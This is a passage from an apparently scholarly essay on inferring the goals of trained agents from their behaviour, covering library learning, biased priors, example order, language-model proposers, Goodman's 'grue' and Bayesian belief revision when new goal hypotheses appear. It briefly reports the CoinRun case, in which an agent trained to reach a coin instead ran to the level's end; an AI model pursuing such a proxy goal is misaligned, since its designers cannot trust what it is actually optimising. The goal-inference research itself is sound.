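Suppose the next 20 agents all have goals that take eight tokens in the starting language. Ten of the goals contain the closed-door fragment and ten don't, and no shorter program explains any of the behaviour. The observer can try 500,000 strings per agent, shortest first. Once the fragment is a single symbol, the goals that contain it take at most five tokens. With nine symbols, there are only 66,429 strings of that length or shorter, so the search finds all ten. It finds few or none of the others, because there are 43 million strings of eight tokens. Nearly every agent will then appear in the record to care about the closed door, when only half of them do.

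In the starting language, the search would probably have missed all 20 goals. The abstraction let the observer find ten of them, but it also biased the record. The observer can easily detect this problem by reporting how many agents remain unexplained. Here ten of the 20 do, so the ten successes may not be typical.

The network that guides DreamCoder's search adds to the bias because it trains partly on problems made from random programs in the library. In the corridor, the abstraction raises the probability that a random program has the closed-door condition in a given slot from 1/4,096 to 1/9. Ellis and colleagues also train the network to put all its probability on a single solution to each problem, to avoid wasting search on different ways of writing the same program. Two goals can agree on the recorded walks without being the same program, but this training would still push the network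 towards only one of them.

### The prior settles ties

When an agent's behaviour fits several goals equally well, there is little effect if the observer remembers all of them, but recording only one can create false evidence for it. Suppose the prior favours one goal over another by two to one, and the behaviour of 30 agents fits both equally well. An observer who always records the more probable goal will record it 30 times, while one who chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities will record it about 20 times. Neither has learned which goal any agent has, but the 30 identical entries look like overwhelming evidence for the favoured goal.

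Psychologists have studied an extreme version, in which each person in a chain learns from what the previous one produced. According to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), a mathematical analysis shows that a chain of Bayesian learners eventually produces hypotheses in proportion to their shared prior, regardless of the starting point. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes a matching result with people, in which the chain drifted towards familiar mathematical functions, such as a rising straight line, whatever function the first person saw. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* adds that repeated transmission can turn a weak learning bias into a nearly universal feature of human languages.

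Unlike these chains, a library learner sees new behaviour in each round, which can correct it wherever the behaviour distinguishes between goals. But a system can lose this protection by accident. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a technical report on 123 rounds of automated skill discovery in a simulated kitchen. Because the simulation was deterministic, the system reused the same random seeds, and its memory was frozen, the robot's attempts were identical for more than a dozen rounds, which could not have supplied any new evidence.

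### The order of examples matters

An abstraction learned early can be reused in everything learned later, so the same evidence in a different order can produce a different library. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley tested this with 570 people in four experiments for *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*. Participants watched an egg with stripes and spots bump into a stick and change the stick's length. In the main version, the new length was the old length times the number of stripes, minus the number of spots. Participants saw three examples, wrote down a rule and predicted the outcome for eight new pairs. They then saw three more examples, with the first three still on the screen, and again wrote down a rule and made predictions.

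One group saw three examples that involved only stripes, followed by three more complicated ones. Another group saw the complicated examples first. The simple-first group's final predictions matched the true rule 44.7 per cent of the time, and 37.8 per cent of its members described the rule correctly. In the complicated-first group, the figures were 22.6 and 6 per cent. In that group, 89 per cent of people began with a complicated rule, and half of those kept it or made it more complicated after seeing the simple examples.

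In one condition, people first learned that stripes multiply the length, then saw examples that fitted two equally complex rules. One rule was to multiply first and then subtract the spots, so people could reuse what they had just learned as a unit. The other was to subtract the spots before multiplying. About a quarter of the participants gave the first rule, and only one person gave the second.

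People might find it natural to multiply before subtracting, so two further experiments reversed the order of the examples. If people reused whatever they learned first, they should now have preferred to subtract first. Only five of the 126 people in this condition gave the subtract-first rule, and 8.7 per cent gave the multiply-first rule, compared with 25.4 per cent in the original order. The order of the examples therefore made a difference, but it did not overcome people's apparent existing preference for multiplying first.

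Zhao, Lucas and Bramley reproduced the effect of order with an adaptor grammar that stored useful pieces. A model with the same primitives but no library did not show the effect, because it usually found the true rule once it had all six examples. Two learners with the same starting prior can therefore end up with different vocabularies if they see the same evidence in a different order.

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, studied similar models on melodies. They warn that an adaptor grammar with a strong tendency to reuse can spread whatever is easiest to reuse, often short repeated runs of notes, before it has found the real structure. In their simulations, every model improved when it could revise its earlier analyses. Revision is easier for a machine than for a person. A machine observer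 can rebuild the library from scratch, as LILO does in every round, or process the agents in several orders and distrust abstractions that appear in only one order.

### Language models bring human concepts

A language model can suggest primitives that the designers did not think of, but its suggestions tend to be ones that people would make. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner whose hypotheses are English descriptions paired with Python programs. A language model proposes the hypotheses, and the learner weights them by Bayes' rule. The researchers compared it with people who had learned 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. With five proposals, it predicted which rules people would find difficult far better than a specialised search system that could try 500,000 programs. The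 researchers suggest that language models learn human priors from text.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, likewise found that language models matched people's behaviour in a rule-learning task at least as well as the best earlier Bayesian models. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a difference between people and GPT in a game where players see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. Players might use a rule, such as "even numbers", or an interval, such as "numbers near 30". In a model fitted to the answers, the weight on rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for GPT, so GPT's hypotheses included no intervals and were in this respect narrower than people's.

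In the corridor, a human bias would help, because anyone who looks at a picture would readily suggest "reach the right wall". It would help less with Brown and Young's agents, because a language model would probably reduce their graded preferences for shape and colour to "get the red cross". A judge that decides which proposals are novel, like the one in CODE-SHARP, applies similar human standards again.

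### Did compression rediscover Schank's primitives?

In the 1970s, Roger Schank proposed that people understand events in terms of about 11 primitive actions, such as transferring possession, moving and passing on information. Critics thought the list reflected his own intuitions. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) applies a version of DreamCoder's method to descriptions of events and reports that it recovered four of Schank's core primitives by compression alone. If so, invented primitives can reflect the structure of the world instead of the designers' expectations.

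Balogh represents an event as facts that hold before and after it. When John gives Mary a book, the fact (John, has, book) disappears and (Mary, has, book) appears. The starting library has four general operators: add a fact, remove a fact, transfer a fact from one person to another, and change a value. If an operator often applies to the same relation, the system can add a version specialised for that relation. "Transfer" with `has` corresponds to Schank's transfer of possession, "change" with `location` to movement, and "add" with `knows` to passing on information. On artificial events, the learned library needed at most 4 per cent more bits than Schank's primitives and covered more of the events.

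The names `has`, `location` and `knows`, however, were already in the input. The system specialises an operator by attaching it to one of these relations, so it couldn't find a kind of change that the data format didn't name. Balogh also generated the artificial events from 14 templates and labelled most of them with Schank's categories. He answers the objection that the method merely groups events by relation by saying that an operator survives only if it saves more bits than it adds. But in his worked example, the possession operator makes up for the bits it adds after five uses. Whether an operator survives therefore depends mainly on how often its relation occurs.

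Balogh then used two collections of everyday events that were not designed around Schank's theory. In one of them, ATOMIC, people had answered questions about each event, such as how someone would feel or what they would want next. A converter turned the answers into relations such as `feels`, `wants`, `needs`, `intends` and `is`. The three most used operators were changes in what someone wants, feels or is. Balogh concludes that Schank neglected mental states. That may be true, but the result partly reflects which questions ATOMIC's designers asked. The data did at least move the library away from Schank's primitives, which covered only 9.9 per cent of these events.

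The strongest evidence for a universal vocabulary would be a library that is learned from one collection and works on another. Balogh tested this with GLUCOSE, a collection of causal explanations of short stories. The table gives the average number of bits needed to describe an event.

| Library | Events from ATOMIC | Events from GLUCOSE |
|---|---|---|
| Four starting operators | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| Learned from the other collection | 35.7 | 33.1 |
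| Learned from the same collection | 35.0 | 32.2 |

Balogh emphasises that a transferred library needs less than one bit more per event than one learned on the same collection. But the library learned from GLUCOSE was no better on ATOMIC than the four starting operators, and the library learned from ATOMIC achieved about a third of the possible saving on GLUCOSE. Every learned library covered all the events, but so did the starting operators, which can express any change in the facts.

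The study is better evidence about the input format than about events. The main operators also appeared when Balogh reduced the starting library to adding and removing facts, so they don't depend on his choice of starting operators. To test whether they depend on the relations, he could replace `has` with several narrower relations, such as `owns`, `holds` and `carries`, and see whether compression combines them into one idea of possession.

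### Grue emeralds and right walls

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about evidence in general. He defined "grue" to describe anything that is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

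Preferring short descriptions doesn't help, because the length of a description depends on the language. Suppose "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the colours swapped. In a language whose primitives are "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs a long definition with a date in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that to learn by induction, we need to distinguish predicates that we can project from observed cases to new ones from those that we can't.

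Goodman's solution was entrenchment, on which "green" is better than "grue" because people have used it in many more past inductions. Library learning has the same preference in numerical form, since it turns a frequently used fragment into a primitive with a shorter code. Howard Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argues that entrenchment doesn't solve the problem. Goal inference adds a further difficulty, because the observer wants to know how the agent generalises, and the agent need not share the observer's habits.

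In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the two goals were indistinguishable, as green and grue are before the date. The designers expected the agent to go for the coin, and `at-coin` is the more entrenched predicate in most people's vocabulary for games. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran to the end. A count of how often observers have attributed a goal measures their habits, so a record of agents whose goals they had checked by moving objects would be better evidence.

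### Keeping rivals and testing them

The simplest remedy for ties is to record more than one goal per agent. DreamCoder keeps up to five programs per task, but it ranks them with the current prior, so an unfamiliar goal may still be left out. Similar programs can also fill the list. For a walk to the coin, the best five might be `at-coin`, `not(not(at-coin))`, `and(at-coin, at-coin)`, `and(has-key, at-coin)` and `and(at-coin, has-key)`. To keep distinct hypotheses, an observer should choose goals that make different predictions in some other corridor.

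Keeping more rival hypotheses also seems to weaken the effect of the order in which examples arrive. In the number game, people who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and they stick to it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore 31. People stick to their first idea more strongly when they have to memorise other numbers while doing the task. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced this by cutting the number of hypotheses their model kept from 70 to 20. But keeping more hypotheses cannot help if the proposer never suggests the right goal.

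Rival hypotheses are most useful if the observer looks for behaviour that separates them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which its result would change the probabilities of the hypotheses. In the corridor, the observer can put the coin back in cell 10. An agent with the visiting goal will open the door and walk to the coin, but an agent with the keep-shut goal can't get there with the door shut, so it wanders in the simple model of behaviour used earlier. If the wandering agent takes seven steps in each direction, its path is about 1,280 times more probable under the keep-shut goal than under the visiting goal, enough to cancel the factor of 729.

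However, the loop can stop the observer from running this experiment. If the two goals are equally probable, an experiment that separates them perfectly has an expected information gain of one bit. At odds of 729 to 1, the gain is about 0.015 bits, so an observer who ranks experiments this way will try almost any other first. The observer can avoid this by choosing experiments as if all goals that fit the behaviour were equally probable, then using the real prior to interpret the results.

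*Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in language models, uses a design that could test for this problem. Each episode starts with three numbers that satisfy four different rules, and each of the four is the true rule in one episode. A goal-inference version would create four agents that behave identically in training but have different goals. A system that keeps repeating a favoured hypothesis would infer the same goal for all four.

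### Pruning abstractions and protecting the starting language

Every symbol in the library makes all the others slightly less probable, so removing unused abstractions partly reverses the loop. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a system that builds skills for web agents, reorganises its library every two rounds, deleting any skill that no successful attempt used in those rounds unless another skill depends on it. Balogh's system deletes an operator if it has saved fewer bits than its definition takes up, which reduced one library from 24 operators to 14.

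These rules remove abstractions that never came into regular use, but they keep the ones the loop favours, because the loop increases the use that the rules count. After the search through the 20 agents above, `at-closed-door` would have a perfect record. Some rules make the problem worse. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that tolerates more errors and longer disuse from older entries, up to a limit. This protects useful skills from a run of bad luck, but in a library of goals the oldest entries are likely to be the closest to what the designers first expected.

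Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend checking directly whether a system uses its library. For goals, the observer also needs to know whether an inferred use depends on the abstraction having changed the prior. One way to check is to infer each agent's goal again with the starting language's prior. The eleventh agent in the corridor would then no longer count as a use of `at-closed-door`, because the shorter goal without it would be 512 times more probable. The observer should check each agent separately, because a library that helps on average can still cause failures in cases that succeeded without it, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* points out.

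Another remedy is to reserve part of the prior for the starting language, as nonparametric grammars do with their base distribution. If the corridor's observer gives 10 per cent of the prior to the eight-primitive grammar and 90 per cent to the enlarged one, the odds between the visiting goal and the keep-shut goal change by a factor of about 570 instead of 729. With an equal split, they still change by a factor of about 205.

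A floor of this kind is more useful when the library is large. With 20 abstractions added to the original eight primitives, the probability of an eight-token goal that uses no abstractions would fall by a factor of $(28/8)^8$, or about 22,500. Reserving 10 per cent of the probability for the starting grammar limits any goal's loss to a factor of ten. The goals that abstractions favour still have an advantage, and the floor adds no probability to goals that the starting language can't express.

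### Finding independent proposers

If one language model keeps suggesting familiar goals, the observer could ask several. This helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It reports that the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people in forecasting crowds.

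According to the standard formula for correlated estimates, averaging $n$ equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation $\rho$ reduces random error as much as averaging $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Forecasting is different from proposing goals, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

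*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 language models on open-ended requests and found that they often gave very similar responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Switching to better models may therefore give the observer better proposals without making them more varied.

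Combining proposers that work in different ways is more promising. An observer could use a language model's suggestions, a search over unnamed patterns like IVNTR's, and libraries grown from different starting languages. A goal that only one of them suggests is worth an experiment, even if the others give it a low prior. But if they all receive the same five truth values from the corridor, none can suggest a goal that distinguishes cell 8 from cell 10.

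## How should belief be redistributed when a new goal hypothesis appears?

Suppose a proposer that sees pictures of the corridor suggests "reach the right wall", and the observer adds a primitive for it. The observer's probabilities for the existing goals already add up to one, so any probability for the new goal has to be taken from them. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to take, or from which goals.

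### Why conditioning cannot admit a new goal

An observer considers two possible goals, reaching the key in cell 3 and reaching the coin in cell 10, and gives them equal prior probabilities. The agent stands in cell 4, between them, and takes one step to the right. If it steps towards its goal nine times in ten, that step has probability 0.9 under the coin goal and 0.1 under the key goal. The observer now gives the coin 0.9 and the key 0.1.

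Updating by Bayes' rule, known as conditioning, cannot raise a goal's probability from zero. Strictly speaking, the right wall has no probability at all here, because the observer assigns probabilities only to goals that the language can state. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) shows that the effect is the same. Conditioning can only redistribute probability among possibilities the observer already had, so it cannot add the one the observer now needs.

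### New names for old goals

An abstraction doesn't raise this problem. The visiting goal from the previous section, "fetch the key, visit the closed door, get to the coin", had a probability before anybody defined `at-closed-door`. What changed was the observer's view of which language makes goals like this short, and the observer can treat that as one more uncertain fact. A hierarchical prior gives a probability to each library $L$ and, within each library, to each goal:

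$$P(g) = \sum_L P(L)\,P(g \mid L).$$

Suppose an observer divides belief between the starting library and one that adds `at-closed-door`. The definition takes 12 bits, so the enlarged library gets a prior probability of $2^{-12}$ and the starting library gets nearly all the rest. Under this prior, the visiting goal has a probability of about 1 in 16 million. The ten goals from the compression example are $2^{43.5}$ times as probable under the enlarged library, so seeing them moves the odds to about $2^{31.5}$, or three billion to one, in its favour. The exponent is the 31.5 bits that compression saved. Conditioning alone raises the visiting goal's probability to about 1 in 59,000.

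In practice, the observer works out a library's probability only when a search proposes that library, rather than listing every library in advance. But the prior already determines that probability, so the observer has no freedom in assigning it.

The philosopher Leah Henderson and her co-workers used a hierarchy of this kind to model how scientists come to accept new theories. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that the hierarchy stays fixed, which limits what a person can later come to consider. The objection doesn't matter for abstractions, because everything they express could already be expressed in the original language. But it is decisive for the right wall, because $P(g \mid L)$ is zero for every library built from the eight primitives, so the sum over libraries is zero too.

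### Reserving probability for "something else"

The oldest proposal is to reserve some probability in advance. In 1970 Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from it. If the observer had reserved 0.2 for "some other goal", they could give some or all of it to the right wall without changing the probabilities of the coin and the key. Nonparametric grammars also reserve probability for new rules, but that probability is already divided among goals the grammar can express.

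A catch-all is hard to update because it makes no predictions. The observer needs the probability of the agent's walk given "some other goal", and that depends on which other goal. Bayes' rule divides by a sum that includes this unknown term, so the posteriors of the coin and the key become unknown as well. Shimony declined to give the catch-all a number, and Wenmackers and Romeijn follow him. The observer can still compare the listed goals and say that the coin is nine times as probable as the key, but can say how probable either is only by assuming that the true goal is on the list.

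A crude stand-in for the catch-all might assume that an agent with an unlisted goal steps left or right with equal chance. This adds one more listed hypothesis, about an agent that wanders, and it can be less probable than a bad goal. On the three walks in the first section, `door-open` is over a thousand times as probable as pure wandering because it explains the first half of each walk, so the catch-all would lose probability when it should gain it.

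Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the catch-all makes sense to the person who holds it. "None of the above" means everything else in some larger set, and it is hard to see how someone could understand a set whose members they can't describe. They admit that this argument may be too strong, since people have beliefs about plenty of things they can't spell out. Goal inference can answer the worry better than most fields can, because once we fix what the observer records, we can define the larger set as every way of dividing possible recordings into successes and failures. For example, there are 256 walks of eight steps, each left or right, and so $2^{256}$ such divisions. "Some other goal" is then well defined, though it still has no obvious probability, and a new sensor would enlarge the set again.

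### Keeping the old ratios

The alternative is to make room for a new goal only when it arrives. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) studied how a person's beliefs should change on discovering something they had not imagined, as Columbus did when he set out for India and found a continent. They assume that a discovery should leave the person's preferences among the old possibilities unchanged. It follows that the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same, so if the new goal gets a share $s$, every old probability is multiplied by $1-s$.

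If the right wall, the new hypothesis, gets a probability of 0.2, the coin's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the key's from 0.1 to 0.08. The coin is still nine times as probable as the key.

Now the observer tests the new goal by moving the coin to cell 1, so that both old goals lie to the agent's left. Suppose the agent's behaviour is 20 times as probable under the right wall as under either rival. (One step to the right would give a factor of 9, and two steps 81.) The probability of the right wall becomes

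$$\frac{0.20 \times 20}{0.20 \times 20 + 0.72 + 0.08} = \frac{4}{4.8} \approx 0.83.$$

A third goal can sometimes change how likely the first two are relative to each other, although the reason is not obvious and reverse Bayesianism, which rules this out, seems hard to fault here. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, your partner tells you she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests something you had not considered, that they may be planning your surprise party. This should make you doubt the affair relative to, say, their simply being good friends, because the party explains away the evidence for the affair but not for the friendship. The right wall may likewise explain away the evidence for the coin, because the only such evidence was a step toward the coin.

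Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no formal rule will tell us which ratios to keep, because two cases with the same form can need opposite treatment. In one case, you are staying with Bob and his landlord and hear singing from the shower. You give each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "a tenant is singing" also has 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Bob and the landlord should stay equally probable, which makes "a tenant" more probable than before. In the other case, someone is about to toss a coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge on that side instead. Heads and tails should stay equally probable, and only the lion should lose probability.

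Either treatment can be right for the corridor, depending on the observer's starting probabilities. Before the new goal appeared, "the agent wants the coin" and "the agent wants something at the right-hand end" both had probability 0.9. If we treat the right wall like the extra tenant, we get the figures above, and the right-hand end rises to 0.92. If we treat it like Stonehenge, the right-hand end stays at 0.9, with 0.70 for the coin, 0.20 for the wall and 0.10 for the key. The first treatment is right for an observer who began by spreading probability evenly over goals, and the second for one who spread it evenly over the two ends of the corridor.

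Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues from Mahtani's cases that awareness grows in two stages, and that we must explain how the set of possibilities changes before we can say how beliefs should extend to the new set. For a goal language, this means first deciding whether the new goal is an alternative to the old ones or a more specific version of one of them.

In the corridor, the wall ends up at 0.83 under both treatments, because the test was equally improbable under the coin and the key. The size of the share matters far more than the choice of treatment.

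### Where the share comes from

Reverse Bayesianism gives a rule for shrinking the old probabilities once the new hypothesis's share is known, but it doesn't determine that share. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that "arational" considerations, to use Earman's word, settle it. No rule determined the 0.2 in the example. The table shows the probability of the right wall after one, two or three tests, each of which favours it by 20 to 1.

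| Share on admission | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 1/3 | 0.91 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

After one test, an observer whose prior was 0.01 thinks the wall is probably not the goal, while one whose prior was 0.2 is fairly confident that it is. By the third test they agree, so the choice of prior matters most when evidence is scarce.

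The last row gives each of the three goals an equal share, but this isn't neutral because the share depends on how many old goals the observer happened to list. Giving shorter definitions a larger share makes the result depend on the language, as with "green" and "grue", and the language has just changed. The most defensible starting point is a track record. Steele and Stefánsson mention economists who base the catch-all's probability on how often a person's awareness has fallen short before. An observer who has studied 50 agents, and needed a goal outside the language for five of them, might reserve about 0.1 for the catch-all. This will be too low if some missing goals went unnoticed, and the track record doesn't determine how to divide the 0.1 among several new candidates.

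### Counting the same walk twice

In the example, the observer admitted the right wall as a possible goal and then tested it, but in practice the order is often reversed. The observer moves the coin, sees the agent walk away from it, and only then asks a foundation model what the agent's goal might be. The model suggests the right wall. Before the walk, the observer might have given this goal a probability of 0.01. The walk makes it seem much more plausible, so the observer admits it at 0.2. The observer then updates on the same walk, which is 20 times as probable under the new goal, and raises the probability to 0.83.

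The observer has now counted the walk twice. Counting it once raises the goal's probability from 0.01 to 0.17, close to the 0.2 the observer gave the goal when admitting it. That 0.2 already reflected the walk, so the walk was no reason to raise it further.

The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out the opposite problem in 1980. Conditioning on evidence that someone is already certain of changes nothing, so old evidence apparently cannot support a new theory. Yet scientists think it can. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory when Einstein explained it in 1915, and the explanation counted strongly in his favour. One reply is that the scientist learns a new fact when they see that the theory implies the old evidence. This reply suits abstractions, because the language could always state the goal and an observer may only notice late that it explains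 a walk. Wenmackers and Romeijn object that the reply assumes the new theory was already among the hypotheses, and the right wall was not.

Their own solution is to set a prior for the new hypothesis after the fact, as if it had been there all along, and then apply the old evidence to it once. They describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant. She expects 1 per cent of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20 per cent if it doesn't. All five test positive, and she realises that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, even without another test. This is reasonable if her prior for contaminated strips comes from something other than the five results, such as how often batches are faulty.

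Goals made up to fit a record don't have that kind of prior. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps over several walks, 90 towards the right wall and ten away from it. Under the right-wall goal, this exact sequence has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-15}$. A program that amounts to "take exactly these 100 steps" gives it a probability of 1. Even with a prior of one in a billion, against nearly one for the wall, the made-up goal is over 100,000 times as probable after the update.

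Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, prove that an observer who scores new hypotheses on past data may never settle on the right predictions if hypotheses that fit the past perfectly keep arriving. This can happen even when the true hypothesis has been on the list for a long time and the priors of all new hypotheses must come from one fixed reserve.

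Their remedy is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the observer's own mixture of hypotheses did. Its probability on admission is then the share it receives, and only later data can raise it. They prove that if the reserve for new hypotheses is limited, the observer's predictions of the next observation will converge to the correct ones with probability one once the true hypothesis has been admitted. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will propose the true hypothesis.

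This rule requires some extra data. If the food inspector followed it and gave contaminated strips a share of one third, she would need three more positive dishes to become 98 per cent sure. An observer of trained agents can usually collect a few more walks easily.

If the observer can't get more walks, it can hold back some of those it has before asking for proposals. The candidates have to differ on the held-back walks, so the observer needs at least two walks with the coin moved, one to prompt the new goal and one to test it. SkillWrapper's check on new predicates is weaker, because the attempts it uses include the pair that suggested the predicate. This overlap matters mainly when there are few attempts.

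A held-back walk also becomes a weaker test as more new goals are tried on it. If one of the old goals is the true one, a given new goal has at most a 1 in 20 chance of looking 20 times as probable as the true one on a fresh walk. An observer who tries 20 unfounded goals on the same walk may find one that does. The observer should count how many goals the proposer went through before one passed, and test that goal on a walk that has not been used for any of them.
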